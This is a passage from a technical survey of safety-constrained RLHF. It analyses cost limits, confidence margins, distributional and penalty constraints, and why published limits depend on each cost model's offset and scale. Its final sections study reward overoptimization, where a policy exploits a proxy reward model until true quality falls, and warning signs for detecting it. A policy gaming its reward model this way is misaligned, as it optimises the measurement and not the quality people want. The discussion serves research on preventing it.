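A developer can correct for known error rates. But training doesn't penalize harmful answers that the classifier misses, so they become more common, and error rates measured beforehand will probably be too optimistic. A rate also counts a mild insult the same as instructions for a weapon. In the table of four models, the one with 1% harmful answers looks nearly as good as the perfect one, although its worst answers are by far the most harmful. Setting separate limits for different kinds of harm, with much lower limits for the worst kinds,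 would help, but estimating very low rates takes many samples. Even with a perfect classifier, a developer needs about 300 answers with no harmful ones to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

An average cost measured on a sample is also uncertain. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the average but add a margin during training and a separate test afterwards. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under the constraint

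$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c] \le \tau$$

where the first term is the measured average cost, the second contains the standard deviation of the costs, and δ is the acceptable probability of ending up with a model whose true average is above the limit. The factor K is larger when δ is small or there are few samples. Dai and colleagues had set their margin d by hand, whereas here the data determine it.

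After training, the researchers score the model's answers to m held-out prompts and calculate an upper bound on the true average:

$$U = \bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here c̄ is the measured average, s is the standard deviation and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If U is at or below τ, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model or try again. With a standard deviation of 10, a δ of 0.1 and 4,000 held-out prompts, the bound is about 0.2 above the measured average, so the model needs a measured average of at most about −3.2 to pass at a limit of −3.

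The margin during training is much larger, because each batch is small and repeated checks on the same data can make a model look safer than it is. With batches of 64 answers, the researchers' formula gives a K of about 0.69, so a standard deviation of 10 gives a margin of almost 7 points. This margin partly addresses the objection to averages. In the opening example, the model with 10% harmful answers has a standard deviation of 3, so the margin raises its average from −3 to about −0.9. The model whose answers all cost −3 gets no margin, so a limit of −2 would accept it and reject the first model. But the standard deviation also includes differences between safe answers. A model whose costs vary between −3 and −15 gets a large margin although none of its answers is harmful.

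Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with a limit of 0 and a δ of 0.1, and all 30 models met the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable support for the guarantee. However, every model also passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test catches bad models, and the limit may have been easy to meet.

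A second experiment used stricter limits on Llama-3.2-3B, with only one run per limit. HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Since HC-RLHF in effect trains toward a stricter limit than the stated one, Safe RLHF might have done as well with a larger hand-set margin. But with HC-RLHF, a developer doesn't have to guess the margin and learns from the final test whether it was large enough.

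The guarantee covers little besides sampling error. With enough held-out prompts, the final test would approve the model with 10% harmful answers at any limit even slightly above −3. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test uses. The most important gap is in the cost model. The researchers trained it only on comparisons, so its zero is arbitrary, yet they call a model safe if its average cost is below zero. A developer can therefore be 90% confident that the average cost is below a limit without knowing whether that limit is safe.

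GPT-4 preferred the answers of HC-RLHF, which uses a margin, to those of Safe RLHF for helpfulness on 55 of 100 test prompts, and preferred Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness the split was 46 to 29. Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the difference in helpfulness, but chance in training could, because the comparison used only one model trained with each method. The usual objection to margins is that they reduce helpfulness, as any stricter limit tends to do in theory. This comparison shows at least that the reduction can be small compared with other differences between training runs.

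### Limiting the distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, compares the full range of a model's costs with the reference policy's, rather than just the average. The method sorts each policy's answers from least to most costly and compares the answers at the same rank. If the trained policy's answer is no more costly at any rank, that policy's costs are called stochastically smaller. The trained policy is then at least as safe on average as the reference policy, gives harmful answers no more often, and is no worse in its worst 10% of answers.

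Training toward this condition requires a number that measures progress. The researchers' method, RAD, uses

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Here Q(q) is the cost at rank q, where rank 0 is the safest answer and rank 1 is the most harmful. The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, and κ is the required improvement. The weights w(q) set how much each rank counts. Putting all the weight on the highest ranks gives conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that here is the average cost of the worst answers. The researchers estimate the costs at a fixed set of ranks from samples, and smooth the formula so that they can calculate how each answer affects the result.

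The subscript + is a problem because it makes the formula ignore ranks that get worse. Suppose every answer from the reference policy has a cost of 0, while 90% of the trained policy's answers have a cost of −12 and 10% have a cost of +20. With equal weights, the counted improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the policy meets a requirement of 10 even though its worst answers are now far more harmful. Its average cost is −8.8, which would fail an ordinary limit of −10. Any policy that lowers the average cost by κ also meets the equal-weight version of RAD, but the reverse isn't true, so this version is looser than the average limit it was meant to improve on.

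Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the ignored part vanishes, but say it typically approaches zero as training converges. Their experiments used Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10. The reference policy's average cost was about 0, so they compared RAD with Safe RLHF at a limit of −10. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model scored as safe, and GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that neither method used in training. The power and exponential versions give gradually more weight to higher-cost answers. The researchers judged helpfulness by the reward model's scores.

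| Method | Safe answers | More harmless than Safe RLHF | Less harmless | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | Similar |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | Lower |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% | Similar |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | Similar |

With equal weights, RAD was no safer than Safe RLHF, as the formula would suggest. Giving more weight to the most harmful answers made it safer. The CVaR version cut the share of harmful answers from 7% to 3%, although its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. This is the best evidence in these experiments against limiting the average, because a developer who looked only at average cost would have chosen the model with more harmful answers.

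The CVaR version was also less helpful, so the objection that stricter safety reduces helpfulness does apply to it. The power and exponential versions seem to be a better compromise. But the same cost model was used to train the policies and to count their safe answers, and its zero point again came from comparisons without safety labels. GPT-4o-mini's judgments are a more independent check, and by that measure the CVaR version's advantage over Safe RLHF is within the variation between runs. The power version's lead of about 10 points is more convincing.

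RAD also requires the developer to choose the weights as well as κ, and for CVaR, the share of answers that counts as the worst. Chittepu and colleagues suggest matching the weights to the use, for example by focusing on the worst answers in medicine. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether κ should be 10 or 5.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit and colleagues keep the average and change how training enforces the limit. Their objective is

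$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

with a KL penalty as usual. The weight λ stays fixed throughout training, and the penalty applies only while the average cost is above the limit. This removes the adaptive multiplier, which can oscillate.

In the two-answer example with a cost limit of 0, the correct multiplier is 1, and the policy should give the harmful answer half the time. With an ordinary fixed weight of 1.5, the policy gives that answer only 27% of the time. With the new penalty and the same weight, the policy stops exactly at the limit, because it gains nothing by lowering the cost further. A weight of 0.5 is too weak in either case, and the policy gives the harmful answer 73% of the time. With the new penalty, a developer therefore only needs a λ above the correct multiplier, which is much easier than finding the multiplier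 itself.

The paper states a different guarantee, that a λ of at least R/ε keeps the average cost no more than ε above the limit if rewards lie between −R and R. The proof compares the policy that maximizes the penalized objective with the best policy that meets the limit. The second policy has no penalty, so its score is its average reward, and the first must score at least as high. If the first exceeded the limit by more than ε, its penalty would be larger than R, the maximum reward, and its score would be negative. This is a contradiction only if the second policy's average reward is at least zero, but it could be as low as −R. Without assuming a nonnegative average reward, λ has to be at least 2R/ε.

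Both versions of the bound are weak at the settings used in the experiments. With a λ of 20 and rewards between −10 and 10, the corrected bound allows the average cost to exceed the limit by 1. Pandit and colleagues describe their cost as a probability between 0 and 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. They say that a moderate λ is enough in practice and that their algorithm doesn't use R.

The measured results are much stronger than the guarantee. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, people judged 43.0% of Safe RLHF's answers unsafe and 8.5% of the new method's. The researchers also changed the cost model and the penalty separately.

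| Cost model | Enforcement | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another team, ranked the four models in the same order. These results are good evidence that the whole method works better than Safe RLHF on such prompts. They are weaker evidence for the form of the penalty, because there was no run with an ordinary fixed weight of 20, and a heavy weight on safety may have been enough to produce the gains.

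The reported limits make this more likely. The researchers list τ as −0.4 and −0.5, but an average probability can't be negative. If they trained on the probabilities, the average was always above the limit, the penalty never switched off, and the method was the same as ordinary RLHF with a fixed weight. If they trained on the classifier's raw scores, a limit of −0.4 is achievable, and an answer with that score has a probability of about 40%. The paper doesn't say which they used.

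The choice of λ also matters more in practice than in theory, where any λ above the correct multiplier gives the same policy. When the researchers fixed λ at 30, every answer moved into the safe region, but many became much less helpful. The penalty may never have switched off, or noise may have triggered it. Training applies the penalty whenever a batch's average is above the limit, which can happen by chance when the true average is slightly below it. A larger λ makes each such correction stronger and pushes the policy further from the limit. When λ varied between 3 and 10, about half of the answers to adversarial prompts stayed unsafe. The researchers chose 20 by trial and say that the best value depends on the task, so the developer has to choose a weight as well as a limit.

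This penalty also doesn't answer the objection to averages. At a limit of 0, both models in the opening example pay no penalty, although one of them gives harmful answers 10% of the time. Applying the penalty to each answer before averaging would separate them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(c(x,y) - \tau,\; 0)\big]$$

This average excess is 0.6 for the model with harmful answers and 0 for the other. Safe answers can't offset harmful ones, and more severe harm counts for more, which a simple rate ignores. Pandit and colleagues rejected limits on each answer during training because they expected a worst-case requirement to make training brittle. A limit on the average excess is less demanding and should be about as easy to train with as a limit on the average cost.

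They do use the per-answer penalty to select among finished answers. For each of 80 prompts, they generated ten candidates and chose the one with the highest reward after the penalty. A human expert judged 76 of the selected answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful, compared with 49 and 44 when the candidates and scores came from Safe RLHF. A developer could drop λ here by discarding every candidate above the limit and choosing the most helpful of the rest. The developer would still have to justify the limit and decide what the model does when all ten candidates are above it.

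## Can a reported limit be reused with another model?

A limit copied from a published paper keeps its meaning only with the same cost model and a similar mix of prompts. With a different cost model, a limit of −3 could require much safer answers than it did in the original work, or have no effect, even if both cost models predict people's comparisons equally well.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

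Suppose one team trains a cost model c and another trains c′. On each prompt x, the second model scores every answer higher than the first by an offset b(x), which can differ between prompts. The offset cancels whenever we compare two answers to the same prompt:

$$c'(x,y_1) - c'(x,y_2) = c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2)$$

The two models therefore predict the same preferences with the same accuracy. Their averages differ, however:

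$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c'] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] + \mathbb{E}_x[b(x)]$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so moving the limit by that amount restores the original constraint. If the offset averages 2, a limit of −3 for c corresponds to −1 for c′. As Latham and Moharrami state, an absolute threshold therefore requires a specified origin for the scores, and a developer has to express the threshold in the same calibrated scores that training uses.

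In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem when they combined several reward models. One combination they wanted to use, the median of the models' scores for an answer, is meaningless if each model has its own offset on the prompt.

A limit relative to the reference policy avoids the problem, because the offset appears in both averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c'] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c'] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c]$$

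Latham and Moharrami add that this is a different constraint from the absolute one, since it fixes only the size of the improvement.

### Where the offset enters training

Offsets don't matter in ordinary RLHF. In the exact solution, an offset b(x) in the cost multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt x by exp(−λb(x)/β), and dividing by the sum of the weights removes that factor. PPO has the same property because it updates the policy using advantages, which measure how much better an answer scored than a second network, the critic, predicted. If all costs rise by 3, the critic's predictions also rise by 3 once it has adjusted, and the advantages stay the same. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) proves that its own policy update also doesn't change when all rewards for a prompt shift by the same constant.

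The multiplier update has no such protection. Dai and colleagues use the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\bar{c}_k - \tau)$$

where c̄ is a moving average of the cost model's raw scores and α is a step size. Any offset in the costs goes straight into the bracket.

In the two-answer example, the harmful answer A has a cost of +1 and the harmless answer B has a cost of −1. At a limit of 0, λ is 1 and the policy gives A half the time. Adding 3 to both costs raises A's to 4 and B's to 2. No policy can then have an average cost below 2, so the limit of 0 is infeasible. With a step size of 0.01, as in the first round of Safe RLHF, λ rises from 1 to more than 10 in fewer than 50 updates and keeps growing. By then the policy almost never gives A, and the reward has little effect on its choices. A limit of 3 would have produced the original policy, with λ still at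 1.

Subtracting 3 has the opposite effect. A now has a cost of −2 and B a cost of −4, and plain RLHF already has an average cost of about −2.24. The limit of 0 is therefore slack, so λ falls toward zero and the policy eventually gives A 88% of the time. λ falls slowly because each step is proportional to its current value. If the policy adapts fully to each new λ, λ is still about 0.3 after 100 updates. A developer who stopped there might think the constraint was useful, although the policy already gives A about 81% of the time.

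A λ that keeps rising or drifts to zero is a reason to check the offset, but a limit that really is too strict or too loose produces the same pattern.

### Changing the scale

Cost models can also differ in scale. In the two-answer example with a limit of −0.5, λ is 1.55 and the policy gives A 25% of the time. If we double the costs to +2 and −2, the same policy has an average cost of −1. To keep that policy, the limit has to double to −1 and λ has to halve to about 0.77, so that λc stays the same. A developer who kept the limit at −0.5 would get a policy that gives A 37.5% of the time.

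If c′ = kc + b(x), with k positive, the translation is

$$\tau' = k\tau + \mathbb{E}_x[b(x)], \qquad \lambda' = \frac{\lambda}{k}$$

A limit of 0 stays at 0 under any rescaling without an offset, which is a practical reason to use zero when safety labels give it a meaning. λ is harder to reuse than the limit because it also depends on the reward model. Doubling A's reward in the example doesn't change which policy meets a limit of 0, but it raises λ from 1 to 2.

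Papers seem to disagree about whether the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) says it is and warns against comparing average score gaps between models. But *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores converge to the true ones up to an additive constant, which would determine the scale but not the offset.

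With ideal preference data, training determines the scale of a reward model's scores, but this doesn't hold for most real reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 between two scores means that 88% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer, while a gap of 4 means 98%. If many people judge similar pairs and 88% of them agree, doubling the scores makes them fit the data worse. But if a large network sees only one judgment per pair, it can often lower its loss by widening the gaps, so the scale depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. Even when the scores fit well, their scale depends on the annotators. If a less consistent group agrees on the same pair only 73% of the time, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.

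The penalty on large scores that Dai and colleagues added after the first round of Safe RLHF shows how much such a setting can matter. Consider an answer that is plainly safe, and leave out the comparisons for a moment. Its cost c minimizes

$$-\log \sigma(-c) + \frac{0.01}{2}\,c^2$$

where the penalty's weight of 0.01 is halved because the penalty averages over the two answers in a pair. The minimum is at a cost of about −3.4. If we include the comparison between two safe answers with a clear ranking, their costs settle at about −2.5 and −5.5. Without the penalty there is no minimum. A limit of −3 is therefore close to the typical cost of a plainly safe answer with the penalty, but could be far above it without one. Real networks can't fit each answer separately, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the effect.

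### Why one correction may not suffice

The offset in the translation formula is an average over prompts, so it changes with the mix of prompts. Suppose c′ scores answers to medical prompts 1 point higher than c does, and answers to legal prompts 1 point lower. On an even mix the offsets cancel, so a developer comparing the two models' averages will conclude that the limit needs no correction. But if the training prompts are 80% medical and 20% legal, the average offset is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the limit should rise by that amount.

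Skipping that correction can change the policy a lot. If every prompt has the two answers from the example, an uncorrected limit of 0 makes the policy give A 20% of the time instead of 50%. If 80% of the prompts are legal, the error goes the other way and the policy gives A 80% of the time. Neither the cost models' accuracy nor their averages on the even mix would reveal the problem.

### How much real reward models differ

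*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct measurements. It covers ten open reward models that rank high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard based on accuracy. Each model scored every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The table shows the scores for tokens that all ten models share, with standard deviations calculated from the published variances.

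| Reward model | RewardBench rank | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B v0.2 | 3 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 5 | −30.4 | 3.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B v0.2 | 10 | −18.7 | 2.4 |
| QRM-Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 16.6 | 3.1 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| GRM-Llama-3-8B | 17 | −14.2 | 0.9 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 19 | −6.8 | 1.6 |
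| ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B | 20 | 0.0 | Below 0.04 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 31 | −5.3 | 1.4 |

The reward models' average scores span 47 points, and the largest standard deviation is about 100 times the smallest. The two versions of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model are the clearest comparison because they share a developer and a base model and rank 3rd and 5th. Their averages differ by 21 points and their standard deviations by a factor of 3.4. A reward target of −25 is 1.6 standard deviations above the older version's average. The same target would have no effect with the newer version, whose average of −9.3 already exceeds it. An equivalent target for the newer version, also 1.6 standard deviations above its average, is about −7.7.

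These differences are probably larger than a developer would find in normal use, because they come from a single prompt and most of the "answers" are nonsense, such as code fragments. Reward models may agree better on sensible answers to many prompts. But even a small fraction of these differences would matter for limits that researchers adjust in steps of 0.25.

Reward models for video show the same pattern. *RewardVerse* (2026) compares six of them on one test set after converting their outputs to a scale from 1 to 5. Most gave scores that fell in a narrow range or were clearly shifted from human ratings. Most scores from an older version of VideoScore were near the bottom of the scale, while many from a newer version were near the top.

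Separately trained models also rank answers differently, and correcting for offset and scale cannot fix this, whatever the values of k and b. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The largest summarization models had similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different initial training runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Agreement fell further on answers from a policy trained against one of the reward models, and these are the kind of answers whose average cost a limit is supposed to control.

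### What this means for published limits

Safe RLHF used a limit of −3 in both its second and third rounds, with a different cost model in each. This is close to a best case for reuse. Safe RLHF trained both cost models from LLaMA-7B, using safety labels, the same loss and the same penalty on large scores. The labels restrict the offset of the scores, and the shared settings should keep their scales similar. Only the data differed, so the two limits probably required similar levels of safety.

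A more precise comparison would need scores from both cost models on the same answers. Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on balanced data from all three rounds and used it to score the language models from every round on the same prompts. However, they show the results as scatter plots without averages, so readers can't convert either limit to the common scale. The prompt mix also changed between rounds, which could have moved the average offset even if the cost model had stayed the same.

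Chittepu and colleagues' limits, −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, are harder to compare. The researchers say their protocol follows Safe RLHF, but they mention no safety labels and don't say whether Llama and Qwen shared a cost model. If Llama and Qwen did share one, the limits permit very different levels of harm. Assuming calibrated scores, people would judge an answer at Qwen's limit more harmful than an answer to the same prompt at Llama's limit about 99% of the time. If each had its own cost model, some or all of the 4.8-point difference could be an offset between the two cost models' scores.

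With separate cost models, an offset could also have produced the low starting cost that led them to set a stricter limit for Llama. Some evidence also suggests that zero in their cost model isn't the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The answers selected for Llama without a safety penalty averaged −3.5 on their own cost model, but such answers scored as highly harmful on Safe RLHF's unified cost model. A cost of −4 is therefore probably not well inside the safe region.

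The two rewards in Moskovitz and colleagues' main experiment have fixed units, so others can reproduce their targets as measurements, although a different intent classifier would make different errors. With reward models trained on comparisons, a developer would have to find the proxy points again after retraining any of the models. Needing a new threshold for each replacement reward model weakens one advantage of keeping rewards separate.

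### Ways to make limits comparable

**Safety labels** are the best remedy for offsets, because they set a zero on every prompt and so remove differences between kinds of prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same point about reward models trained on ratings of single answers, which they could combine without adjustment. But labels fix the scale only loosely, and the boundary can still move with the labelling rule and the training data. Scores can be too high even on an explicit scale. In *RewardVerse*, a model that rated videos by a written rubric, without further training, scored them too high on 15 of 16 dimensions, by 0.77 points on average.

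**Centring** is a cheaper option. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the loss on each pair:

$$\eta\,\big(c(x,y_1) + c(x,y_2)\big)^2$$

With only two answers to a prompt, this doesn't worsen the fit, because shifting both scores can bring their sum to zero without changing the gap. With n answers and all possible pairs, the penalties add up to

$$\eta\left[\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^2 + (n-2)\sum_i c_i^2\right]$$

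where cᵢ is the cost of answer i. The first part centres the scores and the second shrinks them, so for three or more answers the penalty affects the scale too.

Centring determines the offset but doesn't tie it to safety. Zero becomes the average cost of the answers the annotators compared on that prompt. If both answers are harmful, with costs of 3 and 1 on a labelled scale, centring changes their costs to +1 and −1, and the less harmful one looks safe. A policy could meet a limit of 0 by always giving that answer. The zero also moves as the language model improves. If the compared answers become 3 points safer on average, a centred limit of 0 becomes 3 points stricter.

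Research on centring hasn't tested whether it lets a threshold be reused with another model. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that the centring penalty made the separation between good and bad mathematical answers clearer. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tried penalty weights up to 0.1 but left the penalty out of its default settings. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a related penalty that keeps scores between −5 and 5, so that developers don't have to change PPO settings for each new reward model. This helps with extreme differences in scale, but two models with scores in that range can still have averages several points apart.

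Normalizing scores during training is common but doesn't help with limits. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report describes rescaling the combined safety and helpfulness scores to a standard mean and spread ("whitening") to keep training stable and balance the scores against the KL penalty. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training software engineering agents, standardizes Bradley-Terry scores within groups of attempts at the same task because the scores have no shared scale across tasks. Both steps suit a policy update, which depends only on how answers compare with each other. But if a developer standardizes costs within each batch before comparing them with τ, the average is always zero, however harmful the answers are.

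A developer can translate a limit directly by scoring the same answers with both cost models and estimating the scale k and offset b. The estimate of k has to come from score differences between answers to the same prompt, because pooling scores across prompts can give a wrong result. Suppose two answers to one prompt have old costs of 1 and −1, two answers to another prompt have old costs of 3 and 1, and the new costs are 2 and 0 for both prompts. The difference within each prompt is 2 under both models, so k is 1. The offsets are +1 and −1, which average to 0, so a limit of −1 should stay at −1. A straight line fitted to all four points has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.5, and would translate −1 into 0.

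If the original trained model is public, the developer can more easily translate the limit by having that model answer the developer's own prompts, scoring the answers with the new cost model, and using the average score as the new limit. This requires no estimate of k or b, and it uses answers from a trained policy, where cost models' scores differ most. It assumes that the original model finished training with an average cost close to its limit. If the average cost was well below the limit, the translated limit will be stricter than the published one.

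Relative limits cancel the offset if the developer measures both policies on the same prompts. In the example with medical and legal prompts, an error of 0.6 would remain if one average came from the even mix and the other from the 80/20 mix. The developer also has to multiply a fixed margin by k when the scale changes. The main weakness of a relative limit is that it depends on the starting model's level of harm.

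The most defensible approach for a developer with a new cost model is to train it with safety labels, convert the published limit to the new model's scale by scoring the same answers with both cost models, and then have people label a sample of the trained policy's answers for safety. The last step matters most because it is the only one that doesn't rely on either cost model.

### What a paper needs to report

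A limit is reproducible only if readers can work out what it demanded of the policy. That requires:

- **The cost model itself**, or everything needed to retrain it: the base model, data, loss, safety labels, labelling rule, penalties and length of training. Released weights are much better, since retraining can change the offset.
- **Any processing of the scores** before the comparison with τ, including sign changes, clipping, normalization and conversion to probabilities.
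- **The prompts** over which training averaged the cost, with the share of each kind, and the settings for sampling answers.
- **The reference policy's average cost** on those prompts, and the typical spread between answers to the same prompt.
- **The trained policy's average cost, the final λ and β**, which show whether the limit had any effect and whether the policy met it.
- **The share of answers that people judged unsafe** when the average cost was near the limit.

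Dai and colleagues report their limits, step sizes, penalties and sampling temperature, and they released their data and code. They also give human safety judgments, but not the average costs that would connect those judgments to a limit of −3. Chittepu and colleagues give the average cost and λ for every feasible limit in their Llama sweep, so readers can easily see which limits had an effect. But to use these numbers elsewhere, readers need to know which cost model produced them.

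Also scoring the final policy with a public cost model would let readers compare limits across papers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly uses one common evaluator to compare the policies trained with its four reward models. It warns that the reward models' ratings were fitted separately and that their levels can't be compared between models.

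## Can the onset of overoptimization be located?

A developer who sets reward targets at proxy points has to find those points again for each new reward model. Whether this is practical depends on how precisely the developer can locate the onset of overoptimization, and on how far the onset moves when the seed, the prompts or the language model changes.

### How quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the onset for one reward model at a time. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a language model against each smaller model using PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with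 the highest score.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and R the gain in true reward according to the large model. The results fitted two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α and β are fitted constants, with separate values for each method. Roughly, α reflects how much the reward signal helps at first and β how quickly it becomes misleading. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n passed a real test. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

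The peak is where the derivative of R is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log d − β, which gives

$$d^* = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

As a made-up example, suppose α is 1 for both methods, and β is 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, with a gain of 1.25. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.79.

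The second peak's location is very sensitive to β. If β is 0.36 instead of 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 35. But the curve is flat near its peak, so a developer can miss by this much and lose little of the gain. If x is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the share of the peak gain that remains is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, whatever values the constants take.

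| Distance as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 94% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

A developer who trained to a KL divergence of 35 when the peak was at 20 would keep about 95% of the gain. In reinforcement learning, overshooting by half the peak distance loses slightly less of it than stopping short by the same amount. Moskovitz and colleagues saw clear losses after changing their target scores by 10%, but those were large steps. For intent, 10% was about half the range their measurements covered.

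The constants changed fairly regularly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, while β fell as the reward model grew, so larger reward models allowed more training before the peak. More training data also helped, but the constants changed less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

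These laws can't supply a reward target by themselves, because they locate the peak in KL divergence, while a proxy point is a value of the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues also tried to find a formula for that score but couldn't get a satisfactory fit. The shape of the curve is also somewhat uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to win rates for methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, and two curves that fit equally well can peak in different places.

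### Constrained PPO with a learned reward model

The original experiments with proxy points used METEOR and an intent classifier as rewards. In their 2025 work on behavior-supported regularization, Dai and colleagues tested the method with a reward model trained on comparisons. They trained a ground-truth model from Llama3-8B on 57,000 preference pairs. They used this model to relabel 30,000 pairs, on which they trained reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The language model was Alpaca-7B. They located the proxy points by experiment and constrained the reward there.

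The ground-truth score kept changing while the reward stayed near its threshold, and training was unstable. Dai and colleagues conclude that the reward model's score alone may not show when overoptimization begins. This is a serious problem for proxy points, because training can drift from better policies to worse ones with the same average reward. Minimizing KL divergence should prevent the drift, but only if training converges.

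The test may be a little unfair to the method. Dai and colleagues describe the constraint as a ceiling on the reward. If they used All-PPO, they tested the weakest constrained method from Moskovitz and colleagues' original experiments. They also used only one reward, so the test leaves out the main reason for using proxy points instead of early stopping.

Their own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), did better. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model gets a second output that predicts the next token in its training answers. If the policy chooses a token that this output treats as impossible, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value. With all three reward models, the reward and the ground-truth score rose together, and BSPO reached the highest ground-truth score of the methods tested. It also avoided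 overoptimization at KL divergences where ordinary KL penalties failed. This suggests that overoptimization depends more on the direction in which a policy moves than on how far it moves.

### Warning signs that need no ground truth

BSPO's second output also provides a warning sign. Dai and colleagues compared answers written during training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. When the answers contained only supported tokens, the reward model and the ground-truth model preferred the same answer 75.91% of the time, about as often as on the reward model's test set. For answers with unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above chance. In runs with other methods, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as overoptimization began.

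A developer can count unsupported tokens without human ratings. But a language model rarely gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the developer has to choose a probability below which a token counts as unsupported. The experiments also don't establish how many unsupported tokens are too many.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed a signal with a more natural scale. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, s, and training pushes it to discard whatever doesn't help predict preferences. The researchers calculate the average μ and covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for the starting model's answers. They then measure how unusual each new answer is:

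$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

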